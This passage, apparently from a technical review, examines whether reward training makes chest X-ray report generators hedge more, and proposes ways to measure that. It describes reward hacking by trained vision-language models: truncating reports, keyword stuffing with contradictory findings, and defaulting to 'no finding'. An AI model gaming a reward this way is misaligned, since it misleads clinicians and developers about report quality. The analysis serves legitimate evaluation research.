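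Clinicians hedge in their reasoning too. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of clinicians' written reasoning about chest X-rays, hedges appeared in 44.2% of the texts for good-quality images and 84.1% of those for poorer images. A fair comparison would set the model's reasoning against reasoning like this and its reports against radiologists' reports. Comparing the model's combined reasoning and report with radiologists' reports alone probably makes the model look more hedged than it is.

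A change in the mix of reasoning and report text is less likely to explain the increase from SFT to GRPO, since both models write reasoning, but it could still account for part of it. Suppose the reasoning has 20 hedges per thousand words and the report has 5. If reasoning grows from half of the output to three-quarters, the overall rate rises from 12.5 to about 16, even though neither part has become more hedged.

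### More revisits, more hedges

The model revisited a region on 25.5% of test images before GRPO. The paper gives two rates after GRPO, 51.6% in one place and 74.5% in another.

The lower figure, 51.6%, fits the other results better than 74.5%. Chen and colleagues report that 35.0% of the test images needed a revisit and that the model after GRPO revisited 64.3% of those. If it revisited 51.6% of all images, about 44% of the images it revisited needed it, up from 35% before GRPO. If it revisited 74.5%, that share would have fallen to 30%, which contradicts the paper's statement that precision improved. The model revisited 25.5% of images before GRPO, so the 74.5% may be the share it did not revisit then, entered by mistake.

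Even the lower figure, an increase of 26 percentage points in the share of outputs with revisits, could by itself account for much of the rise in hedging. If each output with revisits contains five extra hedges, as the Stage 2 examples do, the increase adds about 1.3 hedges per output. In outputs of 162 words, that is 8 per thousand words, more than the observed rise of 6.3 in "appears" and "suggestive of". The estimate is rough because the outputs may be longer than 162 words, the model may hedge less around revisits than its training examples did, and some of the extra hedges would be other terms.

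It is harder to tell whether the added hedges were justified. The rate of revisiting rose from 26% to 64% on images that needed a revisit, and from about 25% to 45% on images that didn't. If hedges followed revisits, hedging increased in both groups, but more on the images that needed a revisit. Some of the change would then be better placement of hedges, and some would be unwarranted hedging. Separating the two requires knowing which finding each hedge applies to, which a word count doesn't show.

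Stages 2 and 3 use the same prompt but different images. Stage 2 uses 1,909 selected examples, while Stage 3 samples from the ordinary MIMIC-CXR training set. Chen and colleagues attribute all changes in behavior between the stages to the rewards because the prompt is the same, but the different images could also contribute. The paper also reports only one trained model for each condition, so the results don't show how much hedge rates vary between training runs.

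### Label scores and calibration ratings

Agreement with the reference labels barely changed after reinforcement learning, but it should have improved if the model hedged more because hedges improved its label score. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on the MIMIC-CXR test set. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare findings count as much as common ones.

| Model | Macro F1 | Recall | Precision |
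|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 13.55 | 32.34 | 17.25 |
| After GRPO, all four rewards | 13.96 | 32.39 | 18.03 |
| After GRPO, no grounding reward | 13.00 | 30.64 | 26.09 |

Without the grounding reward, macro F1 ended slightly lower than it was after SFT, even though the three hedges had become more common. This counts against the idea that the hedges raised the label-based accuracy reward, but doesn't rule it out. That reward may measure agreement differently from macro F1, and a model can learn wording that scores well in training without doing better on new images.

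With all four rewards, recall stayed the same and precision rose slightly, which also makes a composition effect less likely. If a model had begun to mention many more doubtful findings, it would probably have matched more of the findings in the references, raising recall. If most of the additions were wrong, precision would have fallen.

Flat scores would be expected if the accuracy reward counted uncertain labels as positive, because hedging could then double without affecting the score. In that case, the extra hedges would have to come from another part of the training.

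Chen and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o rate the reasoning for 50 test images on a scale from 1 to 5. Uncertainty calibration, meaning whether the reasoning was hedged and confident in the right places, rose from 2.38 after SFT to 2.56 after full-reward GRPO. Faithfulness to the reference report fell from 2.38 to 2.26, and clinical plausibility from 2.26 to 2.02. They suggest that GRPO improved the calibration of hedging at a small loss of faithfulness.

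The calibration result is weak evidence. The difference of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.13 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also had the reference report but not the image, so it could rate a hedge only against what the radiologist had written. The appendix mentions a per-finding calibration analysis, which would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

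### CURV and other near misses

UR2-MLLM takes its reasoning text from CURV, which is the most obvious place to look for a second measurement. In *CURV* (2025), Wang, Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with two SFT stages followed by reinforcement learning, but without revisits. Their rewards are based only on the findings and impression, not the reasoning, so any effect on hedging should be easier to see in the report itself.

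*CURV* can't isolate the effect of a label-based reward, because it rewards the expression of uncertainty directly. Its abstract says the reward evaluates uncertainty expressions, along with medical term matching and semantic coherence. More hedging after this training could simply mean that the reward worked as intended.

The CURV paper plots automatic ratings of how well the model expresses uncertainty during training and reports an improvement, but it doesn't count hedges. The content of the generated reports changed a great deal during reinforcement learning, with CheXbert F1 rising from 26.83 to 57.12 and RadGraph F1 from 6.03 to 19.54, so a simple hedge count could include a sizeable composition effect. (This CheXbert score pools all labels, so it isn't comparable with the macro F1 for UR2-MLLM.)

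The *CURV* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the weights from after reinforcement learning with GRPO, so anyone could count the hedges in that model's reports. The page doesn't list a version from before reinforcement learning, which the comparison also requires.

For other report generators, there appear to be no published hedge counts, or rates of CheXbert's uncertain label, from before and after reward training. Papers in this field usually report text overlap and agreement on labels or entities. Gundersen and colleagues, for example, compared four rewards on seven automatic measures, none of which counts hedges.

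Several recent papers come close without measuring the change:

- *CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.395 for CheXbert's uncertain class and 0.549 for the positive class, but these scores are for a disease classifier, not for the wording of generated reports.
- Renner and Youssef (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, note that generated reports often differ from radiologists' in their uncertainty language. They address this with SFT and use no reward training.
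- Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that fills in a checklist of 12 findings. A checklist leaves no room for hedged prose.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models that diagnose patients from written case descriptions. The automatic judge used for the reward gave higher scores to vague diagnoses, because a broad category matches many diseases. To counter this, the developers compared each answer with incorrect diagnoses closely related to the correct one, and penalized answers that matched most of them. This supports the concern that a reward can favor less committal answers, but it doesn't show that rewards favor hedging, since a model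 can give a broad diagnosis such as "lung disease" without hedging.

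## What reward-trained generators did instead of hedging

Developers have documented several ways reward training made report generators worse, but increased hedging is not among them. Depending on the reward, models wrote very short reports, called too many images normal or failed to train at all. These failures show that training can raise a clinical score without improving the reports. They are weaker evidence about hedging, because the papers describing them don't count hedges and the usual scores can miss a change in hedging entirely.

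### Short reports under a RadGraph reward

Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards on the same generator, RadVLM, an eight-billion-parameter model they had already trained by SFT. The rewards were RadCliQ, RadGraph F1, BERTScore and GLEU, a relative of BLEU. The table shows their results on a scale of 0 to 100, along with the average report length. Pooled F1 counts all 14 labels together. GREEN is a score that uses a language model to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors.

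| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, macro | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the average report to 93 characters, enough for two short sentences such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax. The cardiac silhouette is normal." The RadGraph score rose by about one point, and every other quality score got worse. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking, meaning that training raised the reward without improving the quality it was supposed to measure.

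Each of the other three rewards raised the RadGraph score more than the RadGraph reward did. One reason may be that the team trained on a "complete" version of RadGraph F1, apparently the strictest of the three versions described earlier, but reported a "partial" version. The reward itself may have risen more than the table shows.

A strict F1 can reward shorter reports. If the reference and the generated report each contain ten items and four match, the F1 is 8/20, or 0.40. Deleting five of the six wrong items raises it to 8/15, or 0.53. A model that can't predict which details the radiologist will describe can therefore score higher by leaving them out.

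Leaving a finding out is also safer than hedging it when the radiologist may not have mentioned it. If the reference doesn't mention an effusion, "possible left pleural effusion" adds as many unmatched items as "left pleural effusion". The RadGraph reward therefore encourages a model to shorten its reports, but to hedge only when the radiologist probably hedged too.

The 15-point drop in pooled CheXbert F1 also suggests omission. Gundersen and colleagues don't state how they scored uncertain labels, but if they counted these as positive, as RadEval does by default, replacing firm findings with hedged ones could not have lowered the score, so the model must have left findings out or got them wrong.

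Shortening a report can also raise its hedge rate without making any finding more hedged. If a report keeps its only hedge while shrinking from 207 to 93 characters, its hedges per thousand words more than double. The milder shortening under RadCliQ would raise that rate by about 21%.

### A garbled report with a high score

Guo and colleagues describe another weakness of RadGraph F1, which can score a garbled report above a readable one. Their example compares two candidate reports with a reference report for a normal chest. The readable candidate uses different words from the reference, such as "cardiac silhouette" instead of "heart size", and scores 0.500. The other contains text like "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and scores 0.750. BLEU ranks them the other way round, at 0.167 for the readable report and 0.029 for the garbled one.

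The paper calls the garbled report only "Candidate 2" and doesn't say whether a model wrote it. It was probably written as an illustration, or was at most a rare output. When the team trained their generator on RadGraph F1, its BLEU-4 score rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123. The score would have fallen sharply if the model had begun to write word lists like Candidate 2.

The trained model's other scores also changed little, and it did not show the damage that Gundersen and colleagues saw. Precision on CheXpert labels rose from 0.526 to 0.529 and recall from 0.431 to 0.440. Guo and colleagues rejected the RadGraph reward because BLEU-4 gave better results (precision 0.569, recall 0.455).

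The two teams' setups differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible factor is the KL penalty, whose base multiplier was ten times as large in REVA-PO as in RadVLM's training. REVA-PO also gives the model a list of likely findings from a separate image classifier, which reduces the incentive to guess or omit findings. A weakness in a reward does not necessarily lead to bad reports, so an incentive to hedge may not lead to hedged wording.

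Keyword stuffing can also work as a hedge without any hedging words. RadGraph F1 compares sets of items, so a report can list an effusion as both present and absent and still get credit for the correct version. Suppose the reference contains "left", "pleural" and "effusion", with the effusion either present or absent. A report that lists both versions has four items, three of which match in either case, so its F1 is 0.86. A report that lists only one version scores 1 if it is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, which averages 0.83 when both are equally likely. The contradictory report has the higher expected score whenever the more likely version has a probability below 0.57.

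This calculation assumes that RadGraph labels both mentions correctly, and no paper reports a generator that learned the trick. If a generator did learn it, searching its reports for "possible" or "may represent" would not reveal it.

### Collapse under CheXpert F1

A reward based on disease labels would test more directly whether such rewards encourage hedging, but training collapsed whenever Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1 as the reward. They attribute this to the score's variance, which was much higher than that of BLEU-4 or RadGraph F1 within groups of four sampled reports.

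Variance alone doesn't fully explain the result, because the method divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, so rewards with large and small spreads produce advantages of the same size. The cause may instead be that CheXpert F1 changes in jumps. One altered label can separate the best report in a group from the worst, and training then reinforces every word in the best report, including words that didn't affect that label.

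The paper doesn't show what the model wrote as it collapsed or how the reward treated uncertain labels, so the result doesn't help settle whether a working CheXpert reward would increase hedging. It does show that a model may stop producing good reports before a small advantage for hedged wording has had time to change how it writes.

### Reports that default to normal

In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) describe a failure in which the model stops identifying disease and writes a generic statement that there is no abnormality. They argue that this can raise its expected reward because normal images vastly outnumber abnormal ones. Once most sampled reports contain this statement, their scores are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with little training signal.

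One team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with several methods and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. For the reward, it summed RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore, which matches medical terms by similarity instead of exact wording.

| Training | CheXbert F1, pooled | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without SFT | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.268 |
| SFT alone, three epochs | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.358 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
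| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| SFT, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.383 |

The drastic failure occurred only when GRPO started from a model without SFT. Zhang and colleagues say this model often defaulted to "no finding" statements but don't report how often. Its GREEN score was still higher than MedGemma's, at 0.225, although MedGemma's CheXbert F1 was more than three times as high. A single summary score can therefore fail to show that a generator misses most abnormalities.

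Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation or by report length, ended well above standard GRPO on CheXbert F1 with the same reward. So the scoring rule alone doesn't determine how the trained model will write, and the advantage that rule gives a hedge could also have different effects under different training methods.

When an image is probably normal, the CheXbert part of such a reward makes a normal report safer than a hedge. Suppose the image either is normal, with probability *n*, or shows pneumonia that the radiologist will report without hedging.

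- A normal report scores 1 if the image is normal and 0 otherwise, so it averages *n*.
- A firm "pneumonia" averages 1 − *n*.
- "Possible pneumonia" averages 1 − *n* if uncertain labels count as positive. Under the other three collapse rules it averages 0, because the hedge also removes the "No Finding" label. (This assumes that the software gives a score of 0 when there is nothing to count.)

When a report contains no other findings, a hedge never scores higher than the better of the two firm reports. Ignoring uncertain labels gives no incentive to hedge in this case, although it gives a strong one when the report already contains other findings. If a CheXbert reward causes drift toward hedging, the extra hedges should therefore appear mostly in reports that already describe some abnormality.

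Generators can also default to normal reports without reward training. On IU-Xray, a smaller dataset, Zhang and colleagues report that their SFT model scored 0 on the five most commonly tested findings because it did not correctly identify a single case of any of them. Its pooled score over all 14 labels was still 0.525, and most of that credit probably came from calling normal images normal. Dr. GRPO raised the score on the five findings to 0.014 and EditGRPO raised it to 0.084, so reward training slightly reduced the problem.

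EditGRPO is meant to prevent the collapse by adding corrected reports to training. The model writes five reports for an image, and a program makes an edited copy of each, replacing or deleting a sentence that conflicts with the radiologist's reference report or adding one that the model missed. Training then compares all ten reports. The inserted sentences come from the reference report, so they include the radiologist's hedges.

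In one version, the program used RadGraph to find errors and excluded observations that RadGraph marked uncertain, so it could correct a false "pneumonia" but might miss a false "possible pneumonia." Zhang and colleagues preferred a version based on a different extraction model, which has no uncertain class and therefore labels a hedged finding as either present or absent. They don't report which label it usually gives.

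The choice of training data can also affect how often a model defaults to reporting normal findings. For REVA-PO, Guo and colleagues dropped reports shorter than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) before reinforcement learning because they considered them too simple to be useful. This probably removed many brief normal reports.

But another of the team's choices could teach the system that doubtful images are normal. Some reports had no positive CheXpert label, not even "No Finding", and the team labeled these "No Finding" by hand when training the image classifier. A report whose only abnormality is "possible pneumonia" would have no positive label, because an uncertain label prevents "No Finding" but doesn't count as positive. The team says only a few reports were affected, and attributes them to errors by the labeling program.

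### A similarity reward and earlier reports

Some clinical rewards compare whole reports instead of extracting labels or entities. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, used self-critical sequence training with a reward based on CXR-BERT, a language model that converts reports with similar meanings into nearby vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated and reference reports. The team argues that this reward captures a report's meaning better than RadGraph's entities and relations do.

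As with the CheXbert vectors in RadCliQ, the effect on hedging depends on how CXR-BERT embeds hedged reports relative to firm ones. If its embeddings of "possible effusion" and "effusion" are nearly identical, the reward won't favor either wording.

The model also takes the patient's previous report, if there is one, as input. Nicolson and colleagues developed a way to use the model's own previous report during reward training, because a radiologist's report may not be available in practice. A model that tends to repeat earlier wording could carry a hedge from one report to the next, even after the finding had become clear. This is conjecture, but half of the patients in the training data had more than one study, so it could affect many reports.

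### Vague findings instead of hedged ones

The closest analogue outside report writing is the diagnostic model described in the previous section, whose automatic judge favored vague diagnoses.

Chest X-ray rewards can have a similar weakness. OraPO's checker, for instance, accepted a patchy opacity as pneumonia. CheXpert also has a "lung opacity" label, which is much broader than pneumonia or consolidation. A generator could earn credit for the broad label without choosing between the specific ones.

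In one of the two cases that Guo and colleagues show, the radiologist described an airspace consolidation in the right lower lung as concerning for pneumonia. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model reported a consolidation in the left lower lobe. After reinforcement learning with the BLEU-4 reward, it reported an airspace opacity in the right lower lung and also called it concerning for pneumonia. The second report has the correct location, but "opacity" is less specific than the radiologist's "consolidation".

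The hedge is absent from the SFT report, but the radiologist used it too, so it is not drift. The reference labels list pneumonia as positive, although the radiologist's report only calls the consolidation "concerning for" pneumonia. If the labeling program generally treats that phrase as positive, a generator can use it to earn full credit even when uncertain labels count as negative.

In the other case, the SFT model falsely reported atelectasis, mild vascular congestion and a tortuous (unusually winding) aorta. After reinforcement learning, the model omitted all three findings instead of hedging them. Two selected cases can't show which response was more common.

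The penalty the diagnostic model's developers introduced might not discourage hedging. It compares an answer with related but incorrect diagnoses, so it could lower the score of "lung disease" without affecting "possible pneumonia", which names a specific disease.

### What precision and recall can reveal

Most papers report precision and recall for CheXpert or CheXbert labels, but not hedge rates. Those figures may or may not reveal more hedging, depending on whether uncertain labels are counted as positive or negative. In the table, a finding counts as correct if the reference report has a positive label for it.

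| Change in the generated reports | Uncertain as positive | Uncertain as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct firm findings become hedged | No change | Recall and precision fall |
| Wrong firm findings become hedged | No change | Precision rises |
| Wrong firm findings disappear | Precision rises | Precision rises |
| The model adds hedged findings that are often wrong | Recall may rise, precision usually falls | Little change |

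When uncertain labels count as positive, precision and recall don't change if a definite finding is reworded as a possible one. When they count as negative, some rewording affects the scores, but changing a false "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" has the same effect as deleting it. Under either rule, adding a hedged finding to a correct normal report lowers recall for the "No Finding" label, because the report no longer counts as a hit.

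Guo and colleagues count uncertain labels as negative in their tests, so their results provide some evidence about hedging. If precision and recall are calculated over all labels pooled together, they can be converted into counts per 1,000 positive labels in the reference reports.

| Model | Correct positive labels | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 431 | 388 |
| RadGraph F1 reward | 440 | 392 |
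| BLEU-4 reward | 455 | 345 |

Under the RadGraph reward, the model produced nine more correct labels and four more false alarms. If it had hedged a tenth of its correct firm findings, it would have lost about 43 correct labels, unless new ones made up for the loss. So a large shift toward hedging seems unlikely, at least in phrases that the labeling program recognizes as uncertain. This is mild evidence against such a shift for one label-based reward in one setup.

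The BLEU-4 run removed more than 40 false alarms. The model might have stopped inventing findings, as in the second displayed case, or it might have begun to hedge them. Either change would raise precision by the same amount. Hedging false findings more often could be an improvement if the images were ambiguous.

CheXbert F1 rose from 0.514 with SFT alone to 0.559 with EditGRPO, while RadGraph F1 fell slightly, from 0.294 to 0.284. This pattern would fit a model that hedges findings radiologists state firmly. Such hedging would lower the RadGraph score without affecting the CheXbert score, because Zhang and colleagues used the f1chexbert package, which probably counts uncertain labels as positive.

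But replacing "heart size" with "cardiac silhouette" could have the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower RadGraph score to the metric's sensitivity to exact wording. The drop was also not statistically significant.

### Why the lack of reports about hedging is weak evidence

Apart from the UR2-MLLM counts, developers don't report that reward training increased hedging. This may suggest that it doesn't often do so, but more hedging would also be much harder to notice than the failures they do report. Reports that shrink by half lower the average length, and a model that calls nearly every image normal gets a very low CheXbert score.

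Hedged sentences look like ordinary radiology prose, so a reader who sees a few examples has little reason to object to them. To recognize "possible effusion" as drift, the reader would need to know what the same model wrote before reward training and how clear the effusion was on the image. A reader could easily miss a rise from 27% to 40% in the hedge rate for effusions, though a model that hedged every large effusion would be easier to spot.

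The lack of documented cases does not suggest that drift toward hedged wording is common. Omitting findings, stuffing keywords and defaulting to normal findings each exploit a particular weakness in a reward, and a reward can have one of these weaknesses without favoring hedges. For instance, under the RadGraph reward that shortened RadVLM's reports, leaving out a doubtful finding was usually safer than hedging it.

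## How hedging drift could be detected

A laboratory that trains report generators can check whether hedging rose by comparing the model's reports after SFT with its reports after reward training, on images kept out of both stages. It already has these models and images, but it needs extra training runs to show that the reward caused the rise, and a better standard than the reference reports to show that the new hedges are unwarranted. The full test has six steps.

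1. Generate reports from both models for the same images with the same settings. This rules out differences in patients, prompts and sampling.
2. Count hedges per finding mention, in the findings section only, by two methods. This rules out changes in length and quirks of a single counting method.
3. Tabulate how each model words each finding on each image. This separates rewording from the composition effect.
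4. Train matched runs that differ only in the collapse rule. This rules out causes other than the reward.
5. Remove the hedges and rescore the reports, then check which reports earned high advantages during training. This shows whether the reward favors the hedge itself or something that accompanies it.
6. Check hedged findings against CT scans or expert readings. This rules out the possibility that the model has simply become more careful.

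### Generating comparable reports

The radiologists' hedge rate should come from the same images as the models' rates, because the mix of findings can differ even within one dataset. *Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) gives the edema labels that the rule-based CheXpert program assigned to MIMIC-CXR reports. Among reports that received an edema label, 41% were labeled positive in the training set and 53% in the test set.

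Generators usually choose words partly at random, so the same model can write "effusion" in one attempt and "possible effusion" in the next. The laboratory should therefore measure this noise by generating two sets of reports from the SFT model and comparing them. The change after reward training has to exceed the difference between those sets to count as drift.

The SFT examples should be ordinary radiologists' reports, without added hedges like those in UR2-MLLM's examples.

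A program that counts hedges should first remove any reasoning the model writes. It should also count hedges in the impression separately, because a model could move a hedged diagnosis from the impression to the findings without adding any new hedges.

Counting hedges per mention instead of per thousand words removes most of the effect of report length. As a further check, the laboratory can repeat the count on images whose two reports differ in length by less than 10%. Because reward training changes report length, these images may be unusual, so the laboratory should also give the result for all images.

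### Counting hedges two ways

One method is to count hedging phrases from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues searched for whole words, ignored capitalization and matched the longest phrases first, so their program counted "suggestive of" only once. A laboratory could reuse this procedure with a longer list that includes inflected forms such as "suggesting". It should finalize the list before reading any output, or it may add phrases that the trained model uses often.

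The program also has to link each hedge to a finding. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, did this by giving the language model Llama 3 8B example reports and having it quote the relevant sentence, then name the disease and the phrase expressing certainty. From "likely pneumonia and possibly edema", the model should extract "likely" for pneumonia and "possibly" for edema. Its accuracy on hand-marked X-ray reports was 97%, or 93% by an average that gives rare categories more weight.

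Those figures may be slightly optimistic, because the team used the same 150 hand-marked samples to refine the method. A laboratory should check the program's accuracy on a fresh sample of reports from each of its two models. If the program misses more hedges in the SFT model's reports than in the reward-trained model's, that difference in missed hedges will look like drift.

The other method uses CheXbert. For each finding, the laboratory divides the number of uncertain labels by the combined number of uncertain and positive labels.

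The two methods treat "appears" differently. A phrase list counts the word wherever it occurs, while CheXbert classifies whether the finding is present. In an example that Smit and colleagues count as correct, CheXbert labeled "Right hilum appears slightly more prominent" positive for an enlarged cardiomediastinum. (The hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung.) Rabaey and colleagues list sentences in which structures "appear clear" or "appear intact". These describe normal anatomy, so CheXbert may have no abnormality to mark as uncertain.

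If reward training doubled the use of "appears", as it nearly did for UR2-MLLM, the phrase count would rise but the CheXbert count might not. One example doesn't establish how CheXbert treats the word in general, but researchers could find out by adding "appears" to a few hundred firm statements and relabeling them.

CheXbert can also label a finding as uncertain when a phrase list detects no hedging. The next table compares the hedge rates from Rabaey and colleagues' hand-marked reports with the shares of uncertain labels, calculated from counts that Smit and colleagues published. Those labels come from the CheXpert program, CheXbert's predecessor.

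| Finding | Hedge rate, hand-marked (MIMIC-CXR) | Uncertain share, CheXpert program (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 87% | 77% |
| Consolidation | 46% | 65% |
| Atelectasis | 38% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 27% | 11% |
| Pneumothorax | 20% | 13% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2% | 22% |

Some of the gaps may reflect differences between hospitals, but the cardiomegaly gap probably comes largely from the method. Irvin and colleagues noted that the program also labels phrases such as "heart size is stable" as uncertain. The effusion gap could arise because a firm mention overrides any hedged ones in the same report.

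The measured level of hedging therefore depends heavily on the method, and only changes measured with the same method are comparable. Even closely related programs differ a little. Manzo and Ive found about 5% more uncertain edema labels in the MIMIC-CXR training reports with the CheXpert program than with NegBio, the older program it builds on.

A rise in both counts would be much better evidence of increased hedging than a rise in the phrase count alone, which could come entirely from "appears".

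### A transition table for each finding

The next step is to sort every image by how each model worded a given finding. The table below uses invented numbers for pleural effusion on 1,000 images. Rows show the SFT model's wording, and columns show the wording after reward training.

| Before / after | Asserted firmly | Hedged | Denied | Omitted | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted firmly | 200 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 240 |
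| Hedged | 10 | 45 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Denied | 4 | 16 | 370 | 10 | 400 |
| Omitted | 6 | 39 | 15 | 240 | 300 |
| Total after | 220 | 130 | 393 | 257 | 1,000 |

The model hedged 60 of its 300 non-negated effusions (20%) before training and 130 of 350 (37%) afterward. A reader who saw only these totals would conclude that the hedging rate had nearly doubled.

In the table, both models reported an effusion on 285 images, either firmly or with a hedge. The SFT model hedged 55 of these (19%) and the trained model hedged 75 (26%). The hedging rate for the same findings on the same images therefore rose by 7 percentage points, not 17.

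The number of hedged effusions rose by 70. More than half of that increase, 37, is a composition effect, because the trained model hedged 39 effusions that the SFT model had omitted and omitted two that the SFT model had hedged. The other 33 come from changes in wording where both models mentioned the effusion. Of these, 20 come from firm assertions (30 became hedged, while 10 hedged mentions became firm) and 13 from denials (16 became hedged, while 3 hedged mentions became denials).

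Chance would produce some changes in both directions, so the test is whether one direction is more common. If gaining and losing a hedge were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about 6.3, the square root of the 40 total changes. The observed difference, 30 minus 10, is 20, more than three times the standard error. The same table should show no imbalance when it compares two sets of reports from the SFT model.

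For consistency, the table should count left and right effusions as separate findings, since a model may assert one and hedge the other. If a report mentions the same effusion twice, the firmer mention can decide the category. Hedged denials count as denied in this table, so they need a separate tally.

### How many mentions are enough

Suppose the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hedge rate from 10% to 15%, using the usual 5% significance level. For two independent groups of mentions, the number needed from each model is

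*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.15, this gives about 680 mentions per model.

Mentions in the same report are not independent, because a report with one hedged finding may be more likely to contain another. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of mentions per report and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four mentions per report, the required sample rises to about 890 mentions at a correlation of 0.1 and about 1,300 at 0.3.

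The number of images needed to detect a rise in hedging depends on the finding. Rabaey and colleagues' 1,473 reports contain 683 non-negated mentions of effusion but only 54 of pneumothorax. At those rates, a generator would need about 1,500 images to produce 680 mentions of effusion and about 18,500 to produce 680 of pneumothorax. The MIMIC-CXR test set that Chen and colleagues used has 3,858 studies, too few for pneumothorax. A five-point rise is also harder to detect when the starting rate is closer to 50%. For effusion, detecting a rise from 27% to 32% requires about 1,300 mentions, or 2,800 images.

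Comparing how the two models word the same findings on the same images can reduce the sample sizes needed. If 6% of mentions gain a hedge and 1% lose one, about 220 pairs are enough to detect the five-point rise. This reduction disappears if the two models' wording varies independently on each image, which is another reason to measure how much the SFT model's own wording varies.

Comparing rewards reliably takes more than one training run for each, because testing on more images doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that hedge rates from repeated runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of two percentage points. With one run per reward, the difference between two rewards would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With three runs per reward, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

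### Testing whether the reward is the cause

The most direct test is to train several copies of the SFT model, each with a different collapse rule but the same images, training length, KL penalty and other rewards. The scoring rules worked out earlier predict how the hedge rates should change.

| Collapse rule | Pleural effusion (radiologists usually firm) | Pneumonia (radiologists usually hedge) |
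|---|---|---|
| Uncertain as positive | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Uncertain as negative | Falls | Rises |
| Uncertain ignored | Rises | Rises |
| Uncertain as its own class | Falls | Rises |

If hedging rises by the same amount under every rule, the cause is something other than the rule, perhaps the additional training or another reward. If it rises only when the reward ignores uncertain labels, that would point to the collapse rule. The most convincing result would be for hedging to change in opposite directions for effusion and pneumonia when "uncertain" is its own class, because a general shift in style would be unlikely to cause that.

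These runs may fail if the CheXbert score is the only reward, since Guo and colleagues' training collapsed with a similar score. Adding a text-overlap reward, with the same weight in every run, could stabilize training, but it would also pull the wording toward the radiologists' and might hide a small effect.

Another test takes less compute because it requires no training. The laboratory takes reports that the model has already written, removes the hedge from one finding at a time and computes the reward again. For example, "possible left pleural effusion" becomes "left pleural effusion", and the rest of the report stays the same. The change in score shows how much the hedge had raised or lowered the reward for that report.

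In the earlier example of a reward that ignores uncertain labels, the report scored 0.67 with the hedge, 0.75 with a correct firm statement, and 0.57 with an incorrect one. If the references contain 40% of the findings that the model hedged, stating all the hedged findings firmly lowers the average score from 0.67 to 0.64. The reward therefore favors hedging them.

Adding hedges to firm statements is just as important as removing them, because it shows whether the reward would also favor hedging findings the model is currently confident about. Some edits require more than deleting a word. For example, "an effusion cannot be excluded" has to become "there is an effusion". A clumsy rewrite could change a text-overlap score for reasons unrelated to hedging, so someone should read a sample of the edited sentences.

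Rescoring shows which wording the reward favors, but not which wording training reinforced. To measure that, the laboratory can save every sampled report and its advantage during GRPO. For each group in which some reports hedge an effusion and others assert it, the laboratory then subtracts the average advantage of the firm reports from that of the hedged ones. If three of eight reports hedge and average +0.40, while the other five average −0.24, the difference is 0.64. A single group is weak evidence because the reports also differ in many other ways. With three hedged reports in each group of eight, about 420 groups would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.1. The earlier calculation with the KL penalty suggested that a difference of this size could greatly raise the hedge rate.

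The two tests are most informative together. When hedged reports earn higher advantages, a drop in reward after the hedges are removed means that the reward favors the hedges themselves. If the reward doesn't change, the hedges only accompany something else that it favors. In the second case, GRPO would still reinforce the hedges, as it may have done with those around UR2-MLLM's revisits, and changing the collapse rule would not fix the problem.

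### Whether the hedges still carry information

A model that hedges more may be expressing its uncertainty about difficult images more accurately. To check this, the laboratory needs to measure how often a finding is present when the model writes "possible", when it writes "likely" and when it asserts the finding firmly. These three rates should differ, with the rate for "likely" higher than the rate for "possible".

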